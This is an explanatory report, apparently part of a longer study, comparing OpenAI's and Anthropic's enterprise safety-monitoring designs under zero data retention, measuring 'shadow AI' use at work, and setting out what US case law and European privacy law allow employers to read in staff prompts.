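OpenAI responded on August 19, about a week after Anthropic's risk report, with a preview of Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, but said it could look for them while keeping its zero data retention (ZDR) promise, because the stored text would stay on the customer's own infrastructure. Automated systems there would read the text and send OpenAI a narrow signal.

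The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers of the preview. It also says The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic customers who disliked the new rule. That is plausible, although OpenAI would have needed a system like this anyway if it believed its own account of the risks.

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which follow a similar principle. Anthropic no longer insists on holding the records itself, but according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the announcement as a retreat after pressure from businesses.

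Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight of the center's members worked on questions such as who holds the keys and when a person may look at the data.

#### The gap before the new system arrived

Until the new safeguards were ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. It later extended this exemption to Fable 5.2. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, but while it lasts, there are no stored records of the kind Anthropic had called essential for detecting attacks spread across requests.

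This may be reasonable, because a large bank with its own security team is less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous new customer, so losing the monitoring may add little risk. But the stolen-credentials argument applies to exactly these customers, since thieves want the accounts of trusted organizations. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the extra risk it accepts.

#### OpenAI's reserved powers

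OpenAI's current terms also allow more storage than its August announcement suggested. Under an option called Private Retention, OpenAI can tell a particular customer in writing that a model is no longer available to it under ZDR. OpenAI then stores the customer's content on its own systems in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. For the interface that most new applications use, OpenAI may store flagged content and a sample of other requests.

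OpenAI applies a second option, Safety Retention, when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This option also requires written notice, but it lets OpenAI staff read content that classifiers have flagged. A customer who chooses OpenAI for its ZDR promise should therefore check when the company can withdraw it.

### How the two designs compare

Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in late November. OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper on its own system in September, and its developer documentation now cites a white paper for details of Private Retention.

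| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | On the customer's infrastructure under ZDR; on OpenAI's under Private Retention | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who runs detection | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on some platforms |
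| What signal reaches the provider | The category and severity of an alert | The launch announcement describes flags to the customer only |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer; OpenAI can take action on the basis of the signal | The customer |
| What remains excepted | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse; legal duties; investigations of severe risks | Legal duties; possibly other flagged content |

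The last entry for Anthropic needs explaining because two of the company's statements appear to conflict. Its general rule allows it to store flagged content for up to two years, including content from ZDR customers. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has moved to the customer's storage under the new safeguards. Both could be true if, for instance, the general rule applies only to requests that a real-time classifier catches before the transfer. A bank's lawyers would want the contract to specify whether Anthropic can keep copies.

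Anthropic's version also makes customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separate options, so a bank that turned on only the storage option would not get everything in the table. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but the bank pays its cloud company for storage and for the traffic in and out.

The bank also loses some functions. With the safeguards in place, it can't submit new batch jobs, which developers use to process thousands of files overnight, or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. If it holds its own encryption key, replies from Covered Models aren't guaranteed to be in a fixed data format. OpenAI's ZDR has similar gaps, including batch jobs and stored files.

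#### What a Safety Case contains

When Anthropic's monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case. The bank can collect the record from its own cloud storage or through an API and add it to the system its security team uses for other alerts. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or replies. To see what the user asked, an investigator has to open the stored conversations separately, so the bank can give many people access to the alerts but only a few access to the conversations.

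OpenAI's customers likewise receive the full alert and investigate with their own records. If they appeal a decision, they can choose to send OpenAI some of the underlying material.

#### When the cloud company runs the safeguards

If a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. Amazon or Google, not Anthropic, is the data processor. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor, but the new safeguards were not yet available there at the November launch.

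This suits a bank that already trusts Amazon with its databases, but it can also split the monitoring of an attack. If an attacker uses one victim's Bedrock account and another victim's account with Anthropic, different companies monitor the two halves of the operation. They could share warnings, but the launch descriptions do not explain how.

#### How far customer-held keys protect the data

The model has to read a prompt to answer it, and detection software has to read the stored text to find patterns. While they do, the text is readable on a computer the customer usually does not run. Customer-held keys prevent the provider's staff from opening the stored copy at will and let the customer cut off access later, but they do not keep the text away from the provider's machines.

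Customers therefore have to trust what the provider says its software does with the text, unless they can check. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali proposes using confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data from the machine's operator while it is being processed. Remote attestation lets the hardware send the customer signed proof of which program is running. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, such as how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because proof for one version of the detection program does not cover the next.

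Services built this way are usually called *private AI clouds*. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they give a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encrypted messaging. Users still have to trust the hardware maker, the network operators and the abuse monitoring.

### What changes when the customer reviews the alert

The customer is often better placed to investigate a flag. Suppose someone at a bank is flagged for requesting code to break into a payment system. The bank can find out in minutes whether that person is on its security testing team and whether a manager approved the test. A reviewer at Anthropic would see the prompt and perhaps an account name, and might close the account of an engineer doing authorized work. The bank can also act outside the AI system, for instance by locking a stolen laptop.

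Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty at night, but a law firm with two IT employees may not read Friday evening's alert until Monday, when an automated attack could already be over. In Gogia's view, OpenAI's design also shifts the work of investigating an incident to the customer. He adds that Private Safety Processing was never meant to serve as a company's forensic record, so the company has to build its own.

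Providers may also learn less about attacks. Investigators presumably had to read at least some of the traffic to piece together the campaign against roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic described in a September threat report. If each customer keeps its own records and investigates its own flags, the provider may have many separate alerts without knowing what connects them. OpenAI's design preserves a little more information, because the company receives the category and severity of every alert and can compare them across customers. Anthropic also does not train classifiers on data covered by its new safeguards, so finding an attack at one bank may do less to improve detection at the next.

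#### When the misuser works for the customer

If an ordinary employee misuses the model, sending the flag to the employer usually works well. Employers have long monitored for insiders who steal data, and they can interview the person, check other records and take away access.

This arrangement works badly if the person who receives the flag is the one misusing the model. That person could be a head of security, or the only administrator at a small company. It could also be the company itself, if its managers are using the model to break into a competitor's systems. The managers would then receive the warning about their own attack and control the stored evidence.

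OpenAI can restrict an account based on the signal alone, so dishonest managers cannot simply ignore an alert. They could, however, tell OpenAI that the activity was an authorized test. OpenAI would then have to judge that claim without seeing the prompts, unless the customer agreed to share them or OpenAI moved the customer to Safety Retention. Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, does not specify what happens if a customer ignores a serious flag or deletes the stored records early. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still stop some individual requests, but they are worst at handling a series of harmless-looking questions.

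Both companies limit these arrangements to customers they have approved, which should keep out many front companies. Approval offers less protection against a corrupt executive at a respectable customer. The customer can reduce that risk by sending copies of serious alerts to someone outside the security team's chain of command, such as internal audit.

#### Whether the monitoring works

Neither company seems to have published detection results for its new system. The launch announcements do not give the share of known attacks the monitoring detects, the number of false alarms per thousand users, or the time from the first suspicious request to an alert. The September threat report shows that Anthropic uncovered at least one campaign that ran across sessions, but not whether the 30-day records were needed to find it or how many campaigns went undetected.

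Anthropic asked customers to accept less confidentiality without showing how many more attacks the stored records would catch. OpenAI promised that customers could avoid this loss, but it did not show that its method catches as many attacks. A useful test would split known attacks across sessions and accounts, mix them with ordinary business traffic, and compare the monitoring's results with those of classifiers that check one request at a time. The provider could publish the results without revealing how the detector works. Until a provider does so, a bank can verify where its records are but has little basis for judging what the monitoring adds.

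### Court orders and deletion promises

A court can require a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against the company. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September, but it kept the data it had already set aside.

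OpenAI later had to produce 20 million user chats in the same lawsuit, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. If the bank's analyst had pasted the client file into a personal ChatGPT account that summer and deleted the chat an hour later, OpenAI would still have had to keep a copy of the output, even though neither the bank nor its client was a party to the case.

ZDR gives the strongest protection against such an order, because a provider can't preserve or hand over text it no longer has. Storage under the customer's control protects against lawsuits aimed at the provider, but it creates new records at the bank. If a client sues over a refused loan, the client's lawyers may ask the bank for the prompts used to write the credit memo, and the bank may have to suspend its deletion schedule to keep them.

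## How much workplace AI use escapes the employer's controls?

An employer can inspect AI use only where it controls the account, the device or the network. Much use happens elsewhere. The security industry calls AI use without the employer's approval or knowledge "shadow AI". Published estimates of how common it is range from about a fifth of workers to more than 90% of companies, mostly because they measure different things.

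### Five kinds of shadow AI

The term covers several situations that an employer would handle differently. At the bank, they might look like this:

- The analyst uses a chatbot that the bank has banned.
- The analyst uses a tool that nobody has approved but that managers put up with. Williams (2026), in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, reports on a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 21% of employees thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as they finished their work on time.
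- The bank has approved ChatGPT, but the analyst signs in with a personal account. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of employees said they used free versions of tools their company had approved.
- A supplier switches on an AI feature inside software the bank already uses. About 95% of users in Europe touch applications with such features, according to Netskope data in Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*. Many of those employers will have approved the features, but some may not know about them.
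- The analyst connects an agent or a browser extension to the bank's systems. BlackFog found that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Security Point Break (2026) reports, from Verizon's data, that more than 15% of users at the average company had unauthorized AI browser extensions.

Blocking a website stops staff from using a banned chatbot on the office network, but it doesn't disable an AI button inside the bank's customer database. Controlling the use of personal accounts requires sign-in restrictions. Agents probably deserve the most attention because they can keep using the analyst's access after the analyst has closed the chat, but none of the surveys below counts them separately.

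### What employees say

Companies that sell workplace technology paid for most of the surveys. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* and HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* both describe a survey by the computer maker Lenovo. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports results from Thomson Reuters, which sells information services to lawyers and other professionals. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports results from PagerDuty, which sells software for IT operations. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an academic study by Project NANDA at MIT. There appears to be no official government survey that asks workers whether their employer approved the AI tools they use.

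| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | What the sponsor counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organizations with at least 1,000 workers | December 2025 and January 2026 | Workers who use AI outside the IT department's governance | Between a fifth and a third |
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals across industries | Report of 2026 | Those who admit using AI tools their organization has not sanctioned | 34%; 27% in government |
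| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at companies with more than 500 staff | Published January 2026 | Those who use AI tools their employer has not approved | 49% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office workers outside IT in four countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | April 2026 | Those who have used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
| Project NANDA | 153 senior leaders, plus interviews at 52 organizations | Published 2025 | Companies whose employees regularly use personal AI tools for work | Over 90% |

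PagerDuty's figure is high partly because it counts anyone who entered even one forbidden prompt. It may also include people who were wrong about the policy, since 29% of those who use AI for work said they were unsure whether their company permitted it. Janke describes the 66% once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI. If the second description is right, the figure for all office professionals is somewhat lower.

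Lenovo's range may reflect employers failing to provide AI tools and training more than employees breaking rules. The press reports do not include a survey question that produced the range, but Lenovo also found that 22% of employees who use AI get no AI tools from their employer and 31% get no training. If the range comes from those answers, it includes people who are not breaking any rule because their employer has not given them one.

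Project NANDA counted companies rather than workers. A company of 5,000 could count even if only a few dozen employees used a personal account, so the result is compatible with any of the others. The result also depends on how much senior leaders know about AI use that staff may be hiding.

The samples differ too. Lenovo, BlackFog and PagerDuty surveyed only people at fairly large employers, so their results are weak evidence about a ten-person accounting firm. In PagerDuty's sample, 40% of workers at companies with fewer than 1,500 employees had entered customer data into public AI tools, compared with 27% at larger ones.

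Sponsors have an interest in large numbers. BlackFog sells software that stops data from leaving a company, and Lenovo sells managed workplace services. Their results may still be accurate, but sponsors choose the question and the headline. For example, Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced that use of unapproved "shadow AI" had tripled to 45% of employees. The report itself, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), says that 45% of employees are regular users of AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not". The 45% in the press release therefore includes approved use.

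### What the traffic shows

Security companies can also measure AI use directly, without relying on what people remember or admit, but they see only the devices, browsers and networks where their software runs.

In Verizon's 2026 data, 67% of people who used AI services on corporate devices did so with non-corporate accounts. The percentage is smaller when measured against all employees. With 45% of employees using AI regularly, an office of 100 people would have 45 regular users, and if two thirds of them used non-corporate accounts, that would be 30 people. A vendor could truthfully report that 67% of AI users are outside the employer's control, or that 30% of employees are. The second figure is close to what Lenovo and Thomson Reuters found. In Verizon's 2025 figures, cited by DomainTools, 14% of employees routinely used AI on corporate devices and 72% of those used non-corporate email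 addresses, which would be about 10 people in the same office.

Netskope reports that between October 2024 and October 2025 (dates from TechCentral.ie), the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organization rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both grew from 4% to 9%.

The number of people using personal accounts may have grown even though the percentage fell, because Netskope also found that the number of AI users in the average organization tripled. In a company that started with 100 AI users, 78 would have used personal accounts. A year later, 141 of its 300 AI users (47%) would have done so. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different companies, but it suggests that approved accounts attracted most of the new users without reducing unapproved use.

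Another measurement comes from LayerX, a browser security company that the network company Akamai recently bought. According to Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), employees held 47% of AI conversations under personal identities. Of the conversations held under a corporate email address, 14.4% ran on a personal subscription that the company had no contract for. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside a business license (47.1% + 14.4% of 52.9%).

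The share depended heavily on the product. Personal identities accounted for more than 60% of conversations on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the consumer version of Copilot, but under 10% on the Copilot included with Microsoft 365. Use was also concentrated among a few people. The average user had 36 conversations, while the top 5% had at least 144 each. An employer that persuaded its heaviest users to switch to work accounts could bring a lot of activity under control without changing most people's habits.

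LayerX observed nearly 20% of employees using AI in a given week, whereas 70% of Lenovo's respondents said they used it at least a few times a week. Part of the gap may come from AI use on phones, in desktop programs and through built-in features, which LayerX's browser tool is likely to miss. Respondents may also overstate their use, or people who use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

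Traffic figures can overstate or understate how much workplace AI use escapes the employer's controls. They include people who use a personal account on a work laptop to plan a holiday, which most employers would not mind, but miss an analyst who photographs a screen with a private phone. The figures also come from companies that have already bought security software, whose staff may behave differently from staff elsewhere.

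#### How much of it is sensitive

Netskope recorded an average of 223 data policy violations per organization each month in AI applications, committed by about 3% of AI users. Source code made up 42% of them, regulated data such as health and financial records 32%, and intellectual property 16%. The typical organization sent about 18,000 prompts a month, or roughly 80 for every recorded violation.

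Employees report much more than Netskope detected. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% said they had entered customer data into public AI tools, and 31% said they had entered financial information. The two sources are compatible because PagerDuty asked whether people had ever done this, while Netskope counted what its customers' rules detected in a month. Half of the organizations Netskope studied had no enforceable data policy for AI applications, so their software would not have recorded any violations.

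### What a personal account keeps and what it loses

If the analyst pastes the client file into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, the provider's trained refusals, classifiers and account bans still apply. The provider may see more than it would under a business contract, because it stores consumer prompts and can compare them over time.

These safeguards do little for the client whose finances are in the file, because they look for dangerous misuse and not for leaks. The protections against a confidentiality problem come mostly from the employer and its contract, and the personal account lacks them:

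- The bank's checkpoint does not inspect the prompt, though a proxy or browser extension on a work laptop still might.
- The bank has no audit log, so it may be unable to tell the client what the analyst disclosed and when.
- The bank cannot apply its own retention schedule, choose the country where the provider stores the data or make sure that anyone deletes it. If the analyst resigns, the chats leave too.
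- The bank's agreement with the provider on training and storage does not apply.

The main AI providers let consumers switch off training on their data, so Akamai's statement that AI companies used the data in personal subscriptions to train their models is too broad. But the bank cannot check whether the analyst has opted out, and the default setting may change without the bank knowing.

#### United States v. Heppner

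Someone who uses a personal account can also lose a legal protection. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that legal privilege does not cover a person's exchanges with a public AI system about a pending criminal investigation (Rakoff, 2026). The question appeared to be new nationwide.

Bradley Heppner, a former executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on his possible defense after he learned that he was the target of an investigation. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home, and his lawyers argued that the prosecution should not be allowed to read them.

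In US law, attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are confidential and whose purpose is legal advice. Rakoff found problems with each part:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, and two non-lawyers discussing the law have no privilege.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose data to third parties, including government regulators.
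3. Heppner did not use Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff called this a closer question because Heppner said he meant to talk to his lawyers afterwards, but they had not told him to use it.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this because the lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reveal their strategy at the time. In a footnote, Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing the information with Anthropic.

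The footnote may be what worries employers most. Suppose the bank's lawyers send the analyst a confidential opinion on a disputed loan, and the analyst pastes it into a personal AI account to get a summary. The client's lawyers could cite *Heppner* and ask to see the opinion. The bank could reply, as Heppner could not, that a company's privilege normally belongs to the company and an employee usually cannot give it up without authority. The case did not involve an employer, so it does not settle that dispute.

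A business account would help with confidentiality, but the model still would not be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning in *Heppner* extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. It is safer for a lawyer to direct the work. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an outside expert can.

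The ruling does not bind other courts, and some may disagree. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier decision from the same district, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and say it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. Until higher courts decide the question, an employer has good reason to tell staff to keep legal advice out of personal accounts.

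### What shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach

The most widely quoted cost estimates come from an annual study that IBM sponsors and publishes. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, and gives two different figures for shadow AI:

- **$670,000** is the gap between organizations with a high level of shadow AI, whose breaches cost $4.74 million on average, and those with little or none, at $4.07 million.
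- **$200,000** is roughly how much more a breach involving shadow AI cost than the average breach.

The larger figure compares two groups of organizations and includes breaches that may have had nothing to do with AI. It got more attention, and people sometimes mistakenly quote it as the cost of a shadow AI incident.

Ponemon estimates the cost of a breach by asking people who know about it what the organization spent on detecting it, notifying those affected and responding afterwards. It also asks how much business the organization lost. Respondents mark their estimates on a number line instead of giving exact amounts, and the researchers extrapolate some of the losses, such as lost customers. In the 2025 edition, Ponemon left out breaches of fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records.

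IBM's 2026 data breach report covers 602 organizations. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the share with shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43%, and the average cost of such a breach rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million, which is $400,000 more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches.

That comparison understates the gap, because the overall average includes the shadow AI breaches. If they made up 43% of the sample, the other breaches cost about $4.69 million on average ((4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) ÷ 0.57), and the gap is about $700,000. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of about $240,000.

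These figures do not show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. An organization that does not know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder, and either weakness could make a breach more expensive. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that the study measures associations, that its sample is not statistical and that IBM sells the kind of products the findings favor. Each edition also studies different organizations, so the jump from 20% to 43% may partly reflect who took part or greater awareness of shadow AI.

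The study also includes only organizations that had a breach, so the bank cannot use it to estimate how likely a breach is after an analyst pastes a client file into a personal account. Most such cases may never lead to one. Multiplying the number of shadow AI users by $670,000, or by any of the other figures, would therefore make no sense.

### Do bans and monitoring reduce shadow AI or hide it?

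Butler writes that outright bans tend to make employees hide their AI use instead of stopping. Many consultants and vendors say the same. This is reasonable, since an employee who cannot open ChatGPT on a work laptop can often open it on a phone, but Butler gives no data for it.

The best available evidence that blocking works comes from Netskope, which sells blocking software. It found that 90% of organizations block some AI applications and that the average organization blocks ten. Over a year, the number of AI applications Netskope tracked grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the number in use at the average organization rose only from six to eight. Netskope credits the blocks, but another explanation is that most new applications have very few users anywhere. LayerX found that fewer than 5% of employees used the tenth most popular AI application and almost none used the thirtieth. Netskope's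 figures also lack a comparison group without blocks and would not include use that had moved to private phones.

Some survey answers support the idea that restrictions lead people to hide their AI use. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that it was not allowed, and 30% of those who use AI for work said they would hide it because of restrictive policies or fear of what colleagues would think. These answers are about what people would do, and do not show whether they would use AI more or less under looser rules. Discipline does not seem to have ended AI use outside company policy. Of those who had done it, 48% had faced formal consequences such as a warning, but we cannot tell whether the warnings worked without knowing how many people then stopped.

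Staff may also take a ban less seriously if they think their managers ignore it. PagerDuty found that 81% believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders than to other staff. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

#### What research on monitoring found

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work for decades, mostly in forms such as recorded calls, keystroke counts and performance tracking. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis of such studies, found that monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction, slightly more stress and slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as breaking rules or wasting time. These average correlations were about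 0.1 in magnitude, and the correlation with performance was close to zero.

A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences between workers (0.1² = 0.01). So the research does not support the claim that monitoring makes staff rebel, and it gives no sign that monitoring generally improves work or conduct. In the studies that are not experiments, rule-breaking could also lead to monitoring, because employers have more reason to monitor when staff break rules.

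Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites studies from 2017 and 2018 in which counterproductive behavior was sometimes more common under monitoring. It also describes an experiment by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people saw a company with heavy monitoring as less ethical and were less likely to accept a job there. Giving the usual justifications for the monitoring did not improve their opinion of its ethics.

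It is uncertain how far any of this applies to prompt inspection, because nobody seems to have published a study of whether it changes how much staff use personal accounts. A scanner that stops employees from sending an account number may bother them less than software that counts their keystrokes, but some may find it more intrusive because prompts can reveal what they don't know or are struggling with.

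#### Offering approved tools

Some evidence suggests that people switch to an approved tool when their employer offers one. In Netskope's worldwide data, the use of managed accounts rose as the share on personal accounts fell. In Europe, over a similar period, the share on managed accounts rose from 28% to 72% and the share on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%. Consistent with this, 63% of BlackFog's respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option.

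These figures do not prove that the approved tools caused the change, because many companies probably bought accounts, trained staff and blocked personal sign-ins at around the same time. The share of people with both personal and company accounts also rose, from 7% to 15% in Europe, and Netskope takes the worldwide increase as a sign that company tools still lack some of the convenience or features users want.

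An employer could learn more by introducing the changes one at a time. The bank might give approved accounts to half of its branches, chosen at random, and add sign-in blocks at some of those branches a few months later. It would need to survey staff anonymously as well as check its network, because a drop in traffic to personal accounts could mean that staff had stopped using them or had switched to using them on their phones.

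## What does privacy law allow an employer to read?

People ask AI systems things they would not put in an email to a colleague. After finishing the credit memo, the analyst might use the same work account to ask about an antidepressant's side effects, a credit card debt, or whether a manager's jokes amount to harassment. According to CBIA's *Judge*, a commentary from a Connecticut business association, employees increasingly use AI tools to research their legal rights, draft complaints and plan claims. If they do this on a work account, the employer they want to sue may be reading their prompts.

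Prompts also contain information about people who don't use the AI system. *Claude, ChatGPT, and Privilege*, from The Employer Handbook, gives the example of a human resources manager who pastes an employee's performance notes, complaint history and leave details into a chatbot to polish a termination memo. The employee has no say in this, and neither does the bank's client when the analyst pastes in a loan history. Their interests can conflict with the user's. A scan that stops the client's account number from leaving the bank protects the client, but it also has to read the analyst's question about antidepressants.

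European law requires employers to justify each kind of inspection. Under US federal law, what an employer may read depends mostly on whether someone consented and whose system it is, so American employers can usually read far more.

### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated handling of personal data, so it applies to the bank's scanner even if no person reads a prompt. The UK kept a similar law after leaving the EU.

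#### A legal basis other than consent

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and the bank needs at least one. Consent is one of the six, but it counts only if people can refuse. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that issued joint advice until 2018, considered employees too dependent on their employer to refuse freely in most cases. A banner saying "by using Claude you agree to monitoring" would therefore do little to establish consent, because an analyst who needs Claude for the job has no real choice.

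The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes the same view of consent in *Data protection and monitoring workers*. It also thinks an employer will rarely need to monitor workers to perform its side of the employment contract. A legal obligation can justify some record-keeping, but the employer has to identify the rule that requires it. For example, the twelve prompts that produced the credit memo may not belong in the loan file, even though the memo plainly does.

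That usually leaves "legitimate interests", which the ICO breaks into three tests. The employer needs a legitimate purpose, the inspection must be necessary for it, and the employee's interests must not outweigh it. Protecting client data easily passes the first test, so the argument is mostly about the other two. The analyst can also object for personal reasons, and the bank must then show that it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

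#### Necessity

The employer has to choose the least intrusive method that works. The Working Party's 2017 opinion on data processing at work predates chatbots, but two of its examples resemble prompt inspection.

The Working Party considered the example of an employer that installs a proxy to decrypt staff traffic. It considered monitoring everything employees do online disproportionate, and said the employer should first look for less invasive options. If some decryption is strictly necessary, the proxy should block suspicious traffic and let the employee ask for a review, instead of keeping a permanent log. The employer can set the proxy to store log data only when it detects an incident. The employer should also consider not intercepting some traffic, such as private webmail, online banking and health websites.

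The other example is data loss prevention software that checks outgoing email. False alarms can expose private messages, so the Working Party wanted staff to know the rules the software applies. It also wanted a warning to appear before the message leaves, so the sender could cancel it. At the bank, the analyst would see a notice that the prompt seems to contain an account number and could remove the number before the security team became involved.

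The Working Party preferred blocking to monitoring where blocking would be enough. This gives the bank a good reason to block personal AI accounts on its network rather than decrypt and read what staff type into them.

Data minimization also limits what an employer may read. In *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026), by Gramano, Hendrickx and colleagues, the labor law scholar Frank Hendrickx argues that it can protect workers better than a general proportionality test, which may turn into a broad judgment of what is reasonable. A bank with an excellent reason to scan prompts could pass such a test while keeping more text than it needs.

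#### Notice and an impact assessment

Before the bank starts scanning, it has to tell staff what it will inspect and why. According to Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter*, Germany's Federal Administrative Court has confirmed that an organization can rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis only if it has properly informed people of those interests. If the bank's only notice is a vague line about "IT security" in the staff handbook, the scanning itself may therefore be unlawful.

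The ICO adds that workers form their expectations from practice as well as policy. If the bank bans personal questions on its Claude accounts but managers tolerate them, it cannot later use the ban to justify reading those questions. An employer also needs to notify workers if it tests its scanner by having staff review a sample of unflagged prompts, because most of that text will be harmless and some of it private.

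The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* says employers must complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what they will collect, the risks to people and the alternatives, before monitoring emails and messages. Prompts raise the same risks, so a bank would be unwise to skip the assessment before monitoring them. If the assessment finds a high risk that the bank cannot reduce, the bank must consult the regulator before going ahead. The ICO also expects employers to seek workers' views as part of the process, and in some countries staff representatives have stronger rights.

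#### Health and other special data

An employer needs a second justification to process information about health, union membership, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. It must come from a separate list in Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not include legitimate interests. The ICO applies this rule to a bank that wants to scan all its email for fraud and leaks. The bank needs an Article 9 justification because the scan could pick up messages to a union representative or an occupational health service, even though the bank is not looking for them.

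The available justifications are narrow. One is explicit consent, which has the same problem as ordinary consent. Another covers duties and rights under employment law, where national law or a collective agreement authorizes the processing. The UK also has one for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, which might cover a search for fraud but applies less well to routinely archiving every prompt.

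Health data is probably the weakest point in the case for storing everything. Among thousands of prompts a month, some will certainly concern health, and the bank may have no legal justification for storing them. Its software also can't filter out a question about antidepressants without first processing it. The bank can reduce the problem by searching only for client data and discarding everything else immediately. It should also avoid products that sort conversations by topic under each employee's name, since a label such as "mental health" beside someone's name would itself be health data.

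#### How long to keep the records

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping monitoring data. The ICO says an employer must not keep the data longer than its purpose requires, and should not keep it just in case it turns out to be useful. The bank might delete a false alarm within days and keep the evidence of a real leak until the investigation and any lawsuit are over.

A large archive also creates work, because employees can ask for the information an employer holds about them. However, Ius Laboris' *Workplace Data Privacy Update No. 7, June 2026* (2026) reports that a French appeal court refused to let employees use access requests to get wholesale copies of their work emails. The same reasoning could apply to chat histories, but the bank would still have to search them and remove details about other people before handing anything over.

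#### Proposed changes

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Ius Laboris' *Workplace Data Privacy Update No 6, January 2026* (2026), an employer could skip the privacy notice under the proposal if it had reasonable grounds to think people already knew its contents. This exemption would not apply to high-risk processing, so it may not cover inspecting employees' prompts.

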